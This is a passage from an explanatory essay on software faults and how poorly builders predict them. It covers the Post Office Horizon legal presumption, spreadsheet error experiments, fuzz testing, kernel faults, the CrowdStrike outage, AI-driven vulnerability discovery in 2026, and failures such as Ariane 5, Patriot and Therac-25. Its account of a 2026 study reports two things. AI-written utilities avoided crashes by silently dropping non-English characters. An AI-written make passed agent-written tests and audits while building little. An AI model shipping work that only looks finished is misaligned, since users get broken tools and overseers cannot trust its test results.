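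The Law Commission, the official body that had recommended the repeal, relied partly on the view that most computer errors are either obvious at once or caused by somebody entering the wrong data. This is close to what Worden expected of Horizon, and the same cases count against it. The presumption is also difficult for defendants to rebut. They need evidence of a fault, but the fault may leave no trace at the counter, and the other side holds the records that would reveal it. At the time of the Dalmellington failures, the other side did not know what those records contained either.

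It is less clear how much the presumption itself contributed to the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known case involving a subpostmaster in which anybody quoted the presumption, though courts can trust a computer without citing it.

Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters for more than a decade, argues that all programs contain bugs, so a presumption that they are reliable is unsustainable (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom contributions*). His premise is nearly right, but his conclusion needs more support. A program with many faults can still produce a correct record almost every time, and the presumption will then usually be true of any particular printout. The stronger objection is that when the presumption is false, the defendant has little chance of showing it.

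Successive governments have resisted change because almost all criminal cases now depend to some extent on computer evidence, and having to prove that every phone and till was working would cause long delays. Baroness Kidron replied, in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, that such widespread evidence can hardly be left above the law.

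The government opened a call for evidence on the subject in January 2025 and closed it that April. In February 2026, with no new policy in place, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. Her revised amendment, which the Lords debated on 10 March, would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. This would largely address the worry about delay, because most computer records in most trials are not disputed.

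Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. After meeting the minister, Arbuthnot had the impression that she meant to deal with the matter through the Criminal Procedure Rules, the courts' own rules on how to run a case. He complained that this would leave the presumption in place. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the March debate, he also quoted a letter in which she said that digital evidence in France must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and that systems in Germany must meet formal test protocols before anyone can rely on their output. The Bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026.

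Restoring the old law would not fully solve the problem. *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* argues that section 69 and the presumption are both out of date, because police and courts now also use AI systems whose outputs are probabilities. A face-matching program can do exactly what its makers intended and still identify the wrong person, so it makes little sense to ask whether it was "operating properly".

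The argument about old evidence also concerns Capture, a program on floppy disks that some branches used before Horizon. According to Westminster Brief, Lord Beamish told the Lords in March that the first appeal against a Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal, with the Post Office opposing it.

### Spreadsheets and their builders' confidence

Researchers can conveniently use spreadsheets to test the idea that people will notice most accounting errors. A spreadsheet is a small accounting program that one person can write in an hour, and the researcher knows the right answer in advance.

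Brown and Gould (1987), in *An Experimental Study of People Creating Spreadsheets*, asked nine experienced users to build three spreadsheets each. The participants were quite confident that their work was accurate, but 12 of the 27 spreadsheets (44%) contained programming errors. They had spent little time on planning or on a separate, systematic search for mistakes.

Nine people is a small sample, but later experiments found similar results. In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko and Sprague (1998) gave students the simple task of pricing a bid to build a garden wall. About a third of the undergraduates produced a wrong model. About a quarter of a group with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet experience also did, though that group was too small to show whether the experience had helped.

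Raymond Panko's review *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* describes an experiment in which students estimated the chance that their own spreadsheet contained an error. The median estimate was 10% and the mean was 18%, but 86% of the spreadsheets were wrong.

Panko attributes this partly to small risks adding up, as they did for the developers who left unlikely problems out of their forecasts. People make mistakes in a few per cent of the cells they fill in. If each formula has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has about an 87% chance of containing a mistake. Someone who is rightly 98% sure of each formula should therefore be much less sure of the total.

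These spreadsheets had none of the complications that hid Horizon's faults, such as records travelling between counters or old figures coming back from the year before. Most of the wrong answers were on the screen when the builder finished. We can't apply the error rates to Horizon, which had professional programmers, testers and thousands of users to find its mistakes. The participants were also mostly students, who had no money at stake and no need to use the spreadsheet the next day. But the experiments suggest that people can miss an accounting error even when it is in front of them.

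Checking a spreadsheet catches many errors but misses some, even when people work in groups. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and asked 60 students to look for them. Working alone, the students found 63% of the errors on average. They then met in groups of three and found 83%. If each student had an independent 63% chance of spotting each error, three students together would find about 95%. The groups most likely fell short of that because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

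## What do failures in operating systems show?

Horizon had one kind of customer, the post office branch, and its makers knew what branches sold and when they balanced their books. The makers of an operating system such as Windows, Linux or macOS know much less about how people will use it. An operating system divides a computer's memory and processor time among programs, and carries data between those programs and disks, screens and networks. Its core, the *kernel*, controls the whole machine, so a failure there can stop everything else running on it.

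The programmers of an operating system can't list, even roughly, the situations it will encounter. Customers attach devices that did not exist when the system was released. Most of the programs that request memory or files from it were written by strangers, and some are faulty. Key presses, network messages and disk operations arrive in a different order every time. The processor also varies. Linux supported 13 processor designs in 2001 and 29 in 2014 (Palix, Thomas and colleagues, *Faults in Linux 2.6*, 2014). Some people also try to make the system fail. Ordinary users encounter a rare combination of circumstances only by chance, but an attacker can work one out and produce it at will, so its rarity in normal use offers little protection.

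### Random and unreasonable input

In 1988 Barton Miller's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison began sending random characters to utilities, the small programs that come with the Unix operating system for jobs such as sorting text. This became known as fuzz testing. The group counted a failure only when a program crashed or hung (stopped responding), so they didn't have to work out the correct output. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of Operating System Utilities*, tested almost 90 utilities on each of six versions of Unix, one of which had been through commercial product testing. Their 1990 paper, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, reports that the group could crash between 25% and 33% of the utilities on every version.

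The group has repeated the test several times. Miller, Zhang and Heymann (2021), in *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, ran it on three modern systems and compared the results with earlier ones:

| Year of test | System | Utilities that crashed or hung |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Several versions of Unix | 25–33% |
| 1995 | Linux | 9% |
| 2006 | MacOS | 7% |
| 2020 | Linux | 12% (9 of 74) |
| 2020 | MacOS | 16% (12 of 76) |
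| 2020 | FreeBSD | 19% (15 of 78) |

In *Fuzz Revisited*, Miller, Koski and colleagues found that every system they could compare with 1990 had become noticeably more reliable in five years, and they could not crash any of the network services they tested. The programmers of those services may simply have expected strange input from the network, while those who wrote utilities expected a cooperative user. But almost half of the programs crashed when the researchers simulated a computer that had run out of memory.

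Miller and colleagues conclude that reliability has at least not improved since then. The apparent rise in the failure rate by 2020 is less certain, because the later tests used much larger inputs. Earlier inputs never exceeded 100 kilobytes, but three of the nine Linux utilities that failed in 2020 needed more than a megabyte to fail. Without those three, the rate is 6 out of 74, or 8%, about the same as in 1995. The 2006 figure for MacOS also understates how often its programs failed, since it covers only utilities run by typing commands. In the same study, 22 of the 30 programs with windows and menus crashed or hung.

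Many of the faults were elementary. The most common cause in 1990 was reading or writing past the end of a buffer, a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for data. Thirty years later, the group found a utility that kept a list of unclosed formatting marks with room for 100 and never checked whether the list was full. That fault apparently dated from 1994. Another utility, bison, hung when its entire input was a single carriage return. To show an error message, it searched for the newline character at the end of the offending line, and it kept reading because the input had none.

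Five utilities that had failed in earlier studies failed again in 2020, but none for the same reason. Programmers had evidently dealt with the old faults, but the utilities contained others that the earlier tests had missed or that programmers had added since.

These percentages are shares of programs with at least one fault that random input can trigger. They don't measure how often a user would see a failure, because few users enter large amounts of random text. The test also wouldn't detect a program that ran normally but printed the wrong answer.

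In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had AI agents write new versions of ten Linux utilities from their manuals. Fuzz testing found 19 distinct failures in the human-written versions and 5 in the AI-written ones. Some of the AI versions avoided a crash by doing less. For example, the human-written version of tnftp, a file-transfer program, crashed while handling certain characters. The AI version silently discards accented letters and other characters outside basic English, so it did not crash.

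Both versions of tnftp shared one crash, which an unmatched quotation mark could trigger. The fault was in a library they used for editing typed commands. Miller's group had found the same fault in the 2020 tests and published a description of it, so readers of that paper would already have known about it by 2026.

Random text mainly tests programs that read text. Ballista, a testing tool from Carnegie Mellon University, tested the functions that programs use to request operating system services, such as opening a file. It called each function with combinations of awkward values, such as a memory address that points to nothing, drawn from a list for each type of value the function accepts. On ten Unix-like systems, between 42% and 63% of the 233 functions had problems with these values, and roughly 10% to 23% of the individual tests failed. *Robustness testing of the Microsoft Win32 API*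 (Shelton, Koopman and Devale, 2000) reports more than two million tests on 237 functions in six variants of Windows, and similar tests on Linux. It singles out Windows 95, Windows 98 and Windows CE as vulnerable.

An operating system's job includes running other people's faulty programs without crashing. If the specification forbids callers from supplying an invalid address, a function that crashes when it gets one still meets its specification. That is a fair reason to call these requests unreasonable when only the function's author uses it, but a weaker one for an operating system. Validation should catch this sort of gap between meeting the specification and doing the job, but verification won't.

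### Where the kernel's faults were

Testing reveals a fault only if a test triggers it. *An Empirical Study of Operating Systems Errors* (Chou, Yang and colleagues, 2001) avoided this limitation by using twelve automatic checkers to examine the source code of 21 versions of the Linux kernel, covering seven years, without running it. Each checker looked for violations of one rule.

One rule concerns locks, which the kernel uses for the same reason as Horizon did. Code that holds a certain kind of lock must not call any function that might pause, for instance to wait for free memory. If the function pauses, another part of the kernel may wait for the lock forever. There is usually enough memory that the function doesn't pause, so code that breaks the rule can easily pass a test. This was among the most common faults the checkers found, and many developers seemed not to know the rule.

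Chou and colleagues found about 1,000 faults in all. To compare parts of the kernel fairly, they divided the number of violations by the number of places where a programmer could have broken the rule:

error rate = violations / opportunities.

If code requests memory in 100 places and doesn't check in three of them whether the request succeeded, its error rate for that rule is 3%. For some rules, device drivers, the parts of the kernel that operate particular hardware, had error rates three to seven times higher than the rest of the kernel. They also made up about 70% of the code, so they contained most of the faults.

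Chou and colleagues suggest two reasons why drivers have more errors than the rest of the kernel. Driver writers tend to know the device better than the kernel, so they misunderstand the kernel's rules. Drivers also get less testing, because only a few sites may own a given device, while every Linux user runs the central parts of the kernel. Error rates were also up to twice as high in the newest quarter of files as in the oldest quarter.

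The finding about drivers became well known, but it later stopped being true. Palix and colleagues rebuilt the checkers as closely as they could and applied them to the versions of Linux released between 2003 and 2011. The kernel more than doubled in size, but the number of faults per line fell. Drivers now had a lower fault rate than the code for particular processors or the code that manages files. Palix and colleagues think the earlier study helped by drawing attention to drivers. Programmers in 2001 could not have predicted which driver would fail or when, but they had a good idea of where to look for faults, and looking there seems to have reduced them.

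Individual faults still lasted between 2.5 and 3 years on average. The kinds most likely to cause visible trouble lasted as little as one year, which suggests that people often found faults by running into them. All these figures cover only mistakes that a checker can recognise from the code, so they exclude badly designed features that follow every rule.

### The CrowdStrike outage

By Microsoft's estimate, about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed on 19 July 2024 after the security company CrowdStrike sent them a small data file. CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches for signs of an attack. Part of it runs inside the Windows kernel, where it can see what every other program is doing, but if that part fails, the whole computer stops. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a fault that had been in Falcon since February.

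CrowdStrike can respond to a new kind of attack by sending Falcon new detection rules, without replacing the program itself. Each rule follows a template that lists the values the rule can check. In February CrowdStrike released a template for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. The template listed 21 values, but the code that collected them supplied only 20.

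For five months this had no effect, because every rule that used the template had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches any value, so Falcon didn't need to look the value up. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value in that field. Falcon tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

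CrowdStrike had several earlier chances to catch the mismatch. The automated tests during development used 12 cases, all with a wildcard in the last field. The stress test used a rule that accepted any value in any field. Several earlier rules had run on customers' computers without trouble, but they also had wildcards in the last field. A separate program, the validator, examined the rule that caused the crash, but it checked the rule against the template, which specified 21 values. None of these checks required Falcon to supply the last value, so none tested whether it supplied everything the template specified.

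Four independent checks that each miss one fault in ten would together miss only one in 10,000. Here, once the template had passed the first check because of a wildcard, it was almost certain to pass the others too.

Nobody at CrowdStrike foresaw this crash, but they could have done so by comparing 21 with 20. On the day of the outage, the company wrote a tool to make that comparison. CrowdStrike also changed Falcon to check the length of the list before reading from it, and added tests that put a specific value in each field in turn.

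CrowdStrike also changed how it releases rules, which may matter more because it limits the damage from faults nobody has thought of. A new rule now goes to a small group of computers first. If they keep working for a while, it goes to a larger group, and CrowdStrike can withdraw it at any stage. Customers can also choose when and where to accept new rules. If the July file had gone first to one in a thousand of the computers it eventually crashed, about 8,500 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Staged release works best when failures appear quickly, as these did. It would have done little about Horizon's Suspense Account fault, which showed no effect for months after the change that caused it.

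Shafique and colleagues ran into the same weakness in testing when their AI agents wrote a new version of make, a utility that assembles large programs from many source files. The agents wrote both the program and its tests from the same manual. The new make passed all of those tests and more than 20 rounds of auditing by other agents, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple program. The researchers discovered the gaps only when they used it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other real programs, and filling them took about another week. Fuzz testing might well have missed the gaps too, since a program can lack many features without crashing.

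### What AI tools found in 2026

AI systems have also become very good at finding faults in code that people wrote. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how a language model from the AI company Anthropic found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. (In 2001 Chou and colleagues had found higher error rates in OpenBSD than in Linux on all four of the rules they compared.)

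The flaw was in the code that handles internet traffic. A computer that sends data numbers the bytes, and the receiving computer reports which ones have arrived. Since 1998 OpenBSD has accepted reports that name separate ranges of bytes, and it keeps a list of the gaps between them. It checked that the end of a reported range was plausible but did not check the start, an omission that was usually harmless. The code that added new gaps to the list had a second fault, which would crash the machine if the same report had just removed the only gap. This seemed impossible, because the start of the range would have to be both before the gap and after the highest byte already reported.

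However, the byte numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock. Suppose the gap starts at twelve and the highest byte reported is two. Seven o'clock is five hours before twelve and five hours after two, so it meets both conditions. The actual byte numbers return to zero every 2^32 bytes, and an attacker could meet both conditions by naming a start about 2^31 away from the genuine data. Legitimate traffic never contains numbers that far apart, so 27 years of ordinary use did not reveal the problem.

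Anthropic ran about a thousand searches of OpenBSD for less than $20,000 in total, which also produced several dozen other findings. The search that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which search would succeed.

The same model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for reading video, which human reviewers and years of fuzz testing had missed. The flaw resembles the one in the shop till. FFmpeg stored each picture slice's number in 16 bits and used the highest value, 65,535, to mean "no slice here". Ordinary video has a few slices per frame, but an attacker could make a frame with 65,536 slices, one of which would be numbered 65,535.

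The total number of reported security flaws has also grown. Publicly reported flaws usually get an entry in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). A separate count was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. Part of the increase, however, comes from GitHub and VulnCheck adding old flaws that the catalogue had left out, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

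The number of vulnerabilities Microsoft fixes each month has risen more steeply. ID.nl's *Patch Tuesday oktober 2026* (2026) reports 208 in June, 621 in July, 398 in August, 972 in September and 1,415 in October. Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025’s annual total* (2026) counts 1,413 in October, 1,102 of them in Windows, compared with 1,273 in all of 2025.

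Specialists did not expect this. *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (Computer Weekly, 2026) reported that FIRST, an international forum of security teams, forecast in February that 2026 would bring about 59,000 CVE entries. In June, FIRST raised the figure to about 66,000. The February forecast also gave a 10% chance of more than 118,000, so the actual number fell within the range FIRST considered possible. FIRST largely had to predict how hard people would look for vulnerabilities and with what tools, which nobody can learn from the code.

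These numbers may mean that long-used software always contained many more faults than its makers knew. The age of the flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg supports this, and Microsoft's programmers are unlikely to have become several times worse between June and October. Years of trouble-free use were probably not good evidence that few faults remained. It is less clear how many of the 100,000 are old, because the amount of software also grows each year and some of the new software is written hastily.

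The more hopeful reading, which I think is compatible with the first, is that people can now find such faults before they do harm. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that Google had found 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in one July update to its Chrome browser. It also reports that the number of entries on the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used had not risen when the article was published.

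 Programmers knew too little about what their code contained, and they can now correct more of it.

Attackers use only a small share of the flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 flaws first known to be exploited in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of those published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The proportion was similar among flaws that people had found with AI, at 14 out of 1,061. Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws in 2026 by October. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that only 26 Microsoft flaws had joined the US government's list of exploited flaws that year.

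The steady 1.4% is less reassuring because the total is growing so fast. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that by November VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws that year to its own list of exploited ones. If that figure is comparable with the 495 for January to June, about 870 came in the following four and a half months. The percentage also covers only deliberate attacks that somebody noticed, so it leaves out accidental failures such as the mismatch that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024.

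Finding a flaw does no good until somebody repairs it and users install the repair. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Anthropic's model had found. Companies often test each Microsoft update before installing it, in case it interferes with their other software, and larger updates give them more to test. Their caution has some basis, because Microsoft had to issue an emergency patch in September to repair what that month's fixes had broken (Tom's Guide, *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws*, 2026).

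## How has safety-critical software fared?

Faults in utilities and web browsers mostly waste people's time or money. A fault in safety-critical software can injure or kill someone, and the public hears about such faults mainly through lists of disasters. *Software Horror Stories*, an online collection, includes a failed missile interception, delayed Space Shuttle missions and aircraft software that gave pilots inappropriate responses. Such lists leave out the launches, flights and treatments that went well, so we can't use them to estimate how often safety-critical software fails. But investigators have examined a few of the disasters far more closely than anyone usually examines working software, so these cases provide unusually good evidence about why nobody prevented the failure.

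### Two systems outside their expected conditions

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The official inquiry traced the loss to software that had worked well on the previous rocket, Ariane 4 (Lions, 1996, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*).

The software belonged to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. One part of the program aligned the unit while the rocket was on the launch pad. Its results were meaningless after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, this had allowed engineers to restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment, and they had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept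 it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

One number in the alignment code grew with the rocket's horizontal speed. The program converted it from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit whole number, whose maximum is 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number exceeded that limit. The unit's computer detected the error and shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup unit ran the same program and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

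The engineers had identified seven variables that might not fit after conversion and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload down, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That was true of the horizontal-speed variable on Ariane 4. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, and Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked the variable against it. Full-flight simulations included the path but used a software substitute for the unit. After the accident, engineers ran the real program with the real flight path and reproduced the failure.

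The shutdown rule made the error fatal. Its designers had been thinking of random hardware faults. A second identical unit is a good defence against those, but it offers no protection against a fault in a program that both units run.

The Patriot, a US Army missile-defence system, was also used in conditions its designers had not expected. On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there did not fire at the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the battery had been running for more than 100 hours. The designers had expected a Patriot to run for only a few hours before being moved.

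The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, as one third is in decimal, so the program stored a version cut to 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, works out that the stored value was too small by about one part in 2^20, or roughly a millionth. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error in the time was

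360,000 × 2^−20 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

Once the radar had detected a possible Scud, the program predicted where the missile would appear next and searched only a small area around that point. According to GAO, the clock error that built up over 100 hours of running shifted this area by 687 metres.

A slow clock alone should not have caused this, because the prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are slow by a third of a second, the error almost disappears when the program subtracts one from the other. But programmers had recently added a more accurate conversion routine to help the Patriot track fast missiles. The program needed the routine in about half a dozen places, and they missed at least one. As Skeel explains, the program was now subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled.

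The Army knew about the problem two weeks before the attack. On 11 February, it received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours, and the Patriot would lose its target. Officials released corrected software on 16 February, but it reached Dhahran the day after the attack. They did not calculate the 20-hour limit. On 21 February, they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long, because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock.

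According to *Software Horror Stories*, the specification called for 14 hours of continuous running. At the rate in the Israeli data, the shift after 14 hours would have been 35%, so a battery run within specification should still have tracked a Scud. Even a correct clock might not have saved the 28 soldiers, since Skeel also mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

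### Two faults of timing

Ariane 5 would probably have failed every time it flew that path. Some faults are harder to find because they depend on events happening in a particular order within a few seconds.

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, from only 11 machines. The machine could treat shallow tumours with an electron beam, or deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by aiming a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, puts the stronger beam's current at about 100 times that of the weaker one. If the target was not in place, the stronger beam would give the patient a massive overdose.

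In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return through the remaining fields. Meanwhile, the machine was setting its magnets, which took about eight seconds. The program was supposed to check for corrections during this time, but a coding error switched the check off after the first magnet. If an operator finished a correction within the eight seconds, only part of the program acted on it, so the machine moved its equipment into position for electrons but kept the beam settings for X-rays.

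Only fast typing triggered the fault, and this operator had become fast with practice. The clinic had treated more than 500 patients on the machine in two years without a serious accident. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. It often stopped for trivial reasons, so she pressed the key to proceed. Later simulations suggested that the patient, who died five months after the accident, had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180.

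AECL's engineers could not reproduce the malfunction, and one reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. The clinic put the machine back into service. Three weeks after the first accident, the same operator made the same quick correction, and the overdose killed a second patient. This time she remembered exactly what she had typed. She and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, practised until they could produce the malfunction at will. AECL's engineers reproduced it only after Hager explained that they had to type quickly.

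An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had the same fault but also had independent circuits that stopped the beam from turning on with the wrong settings. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 sometimes blew its fuses three times a week when new students were learning to use it, because they made unusual mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. A physicist there traced the blown fuses to the software only after hearing about the accidents in Texas. AECL had left some of the hardware protections out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. The Therac-20's clean injury record was evidence that its software and circuits were safe together, but only weak evidence that the software was safe by itself.

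AECL also predicted how often the machine would fail. Its 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and gave, without justification, a probability of four in a billion that the computer would select the wrong mode. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, the company modified a switch mechanism and told users that its hazard analysis showed at least a 100,000-fold improvement. The two patients in Texas received their overdoses the following spring. Another overdose, in Washington state in January 1987, came from a different software fault.

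A timing fault also stopped the first attempt to launch the Space Shuttle, on 10 April 1981. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981), written by the deputy chief of NASA's spacecraft software division, describes the fault. Four of the Shuttle's computers ran identical software, so one fault could disable all of them. NASA had therefore put a separately written backup program on a fifth computer. The backup stayed synchronised with the other four by monitoring their data traffic, and it stopped monitoring any line on which data arrived at an unexpected time. When engineers tried to start the backup about 20 minutes before the scheduled launch, it could not synchronise with the others.

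The fault lay in how the first computer to be switched on set a start time for its repeating tasks. It took the current time from the top entry in a queue of scheduled events, or from its own clock if the queue was empty. Two years earlier, programmers had added a shared routine that put a short delay in the queue, so the queue was no longer empty at switch-on. This did no harm at first, because the delay was so short that its entry was close to the current time. A year later, they lengthened the delay slightly to solve another problem. From then on, there was a 1-in-67 chance that the computer would calculate a start time, treat it as already past and postpone most tasks by one cycle. A few tasks did not depend on this calculation and ran on time, so the backup registered them as a cycle early.

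Testers could easily miss this fault. Most simulations skipped the full start-up because it took too long, and testers who included it would have needed about 46 fresh starts for an even chance of seeing the fault. One laboratory apparently saw it about four months before the flight, but nobody recognised it.

The engineers restarted the computers, and the Shuttle launched two days later. They didn't find the full cause of the fault until about eight hours after launch. But they knew that computers that started in step would stay in step, and they had checked that these had started in step, so they could make a sound prediction about the flight without being able to explain the fault.

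### Faults in the requirements

Leveson and Turner consider the Therac-25 fairly unusual because coding errors contributed to the accidents. In most computer-related accidents, they argue, the error is in the requirements, which leave something out or mishandle some condition in the system's state or surroundings. The program is then dangerous even though it does what its specification says.

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, found a similar pattern in errors that testers caught before launch. Lutz examined errors found in the software of two spacecraft after its parts had been put together, and classed 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related. These came mainly from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the system.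 But testing does not reveal every missing requirement. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, point out that engineers on projects such as spacecraft go on discovering requirements after deployment.

The Ariane 5 inquiry noted that the supplier of the inertial unit had only followed its specification when it made the computer shut down. Anyone who had the code and knew the rocket's speed could have worked out that the unit would fail. The engineers were wrong about the conditions the program would meet, which qualifies the claim that programmers can't predict their programs. Better knowledge of programming would have done little to correct this mistake, but someone who knew Ariane 5's flight path and asked which assumptions had come from Ariane 4 might have caught it.

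The distinction between coding errors and requirements errors is less useful to people who depend on the system, since a passenger is in equal danger from either. It is also easy to apply too broadly, because after almost any accident somebody can say that the specification should have covered the case. The Patriot failure was both a coding error, because a programmer left out a call to a routine, and a requirements error, because the Army used the system in a way the specification did not allow for. The Shuttle and Therac-25 faults are clearer examples of programmers failing to predict complex software, because people who knew those programs well did not foresee how two parts of the code would interact.

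### Programs with good records

The Shuttle's flight software later became a standard example of how reliable a program can be. Charles Fishman reported in *Fast Company* in 1996 that the last three versions, each about 420,000 lines long, had one error each, and the last 11 versions had 17 in total. *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, by the computer scientist Tony Hoare (1996), gives a crude estimate of one to ten errors per thousand lines for professional software on delivery. At that rate, a 420,000-line program would have 420 to 4,200 errors.

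The real difference may be smaller, because the 17 errors are only the ones people found. Dividing the 17 by 11 × 420,000 lines would also be misleading, since each version reused much of the one before. By the 1990s, NASA had spent years correcting the software. Trained crews used it on planned missions they had rehearsed in simulators, so its operational profile was much narrower than that of an operating system. Even so, the record shows that a program of several hundred thousand lines need not fail often.

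Airliners have a good record too, over far more hours of use. Hoare noted in 1996 that aircraft were flying with millions of lines of software, although much of it was not safety-critical. MacKenzie's survey of deaths up to the end of 1992 does not list software error as the main cause of any airliner crash. The worst exceptions came in 2018 and 2019, when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor. This was largely a requirements fault of the kind Leveson and Turner describe, because the designers had specified a system that relied on one sensor.

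The year 2000 problem is the best-known software failure that people predicted. For decades, programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of the year. When 99 gave way to 00, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 0 and get −65 instead of 35. People knew the exact date of the failure and what the fault looked like in the code, and they could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward.

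Governments and companies probably spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, and few serious failures followed. In one, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results from Down's syndrome screening. Critics have pointed out that countries that spent little also had few problems, which suggests that some of the money was wasted. But those countries often relied less on computers, and many used foreign software that its makers had already repaired. Forecasters were right about the fault and its date but much less accurate about how many systems would fail and how badly, and some predicted a general collapse.

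### Counting the deaths

MacKenzie came closer to measuring the harm than the lists of disasters do. He searched a computing newsletter that had collected reports of accidents since 1976, looked for official inquiries into each fatal case, and sorted the deaths by their main computer-related cause. He counted 1,075 deaths worldwide to the end of 1992, plus an uncertain number from one hospital.

| Main cause | Deaths | Share of the 1,075 |
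|---|---|---|
| Interaction between people and computers | 988 | 92% |
| Physical fault or interference | 48 | 4% |
| Software error | 30 | 3% |
| Too little information to tell | 9 | 1% |

All 30 deaths from software error came from two cases, the Scud attack at Dhahran (28) and the Therac-25 (2). MacKenzie counted fewer Therac-25 deaths than some accounts do because he left out overdosed patients who were already dying of cancer. Three aviation disasters caused 816 deaths, about three quarters of the total, so the percentages would be very different if one of them had not happened.

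MacKenzie puts total computer-related deaths at 1,100 ± 1,000. A stricter definition of "computer-related" could reduce the total to about 100, while accidents not reported in the English-language press might nearly double it. Deaths from software error may be especially easy to miss, because a faulty program usually leaves no broken part for investigators to find. The count also isn't adjusted for exposure, such as hours flown or patients treated, so it can't be used to estimate the risk of any particular system. For comparison, MacKenzie notes that 4,274 people died on British roads in 1992 alone.

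The size of the largest category does not mean that operators caused most of the deaths. At a hospital in North Staffordshire, staff had always corrected radiation doses by hand when the machine was closer to the patient's skin than usual. In 1982 the hospital introduced planning software that already made this correction. The program calculated correctly throughout, but nobody realised it included the correction, so staff went on making it by hand too. About 1,000 cancer patients received too little radiation over nine years, and the clinical verdict was that "tens" of them died as a result.

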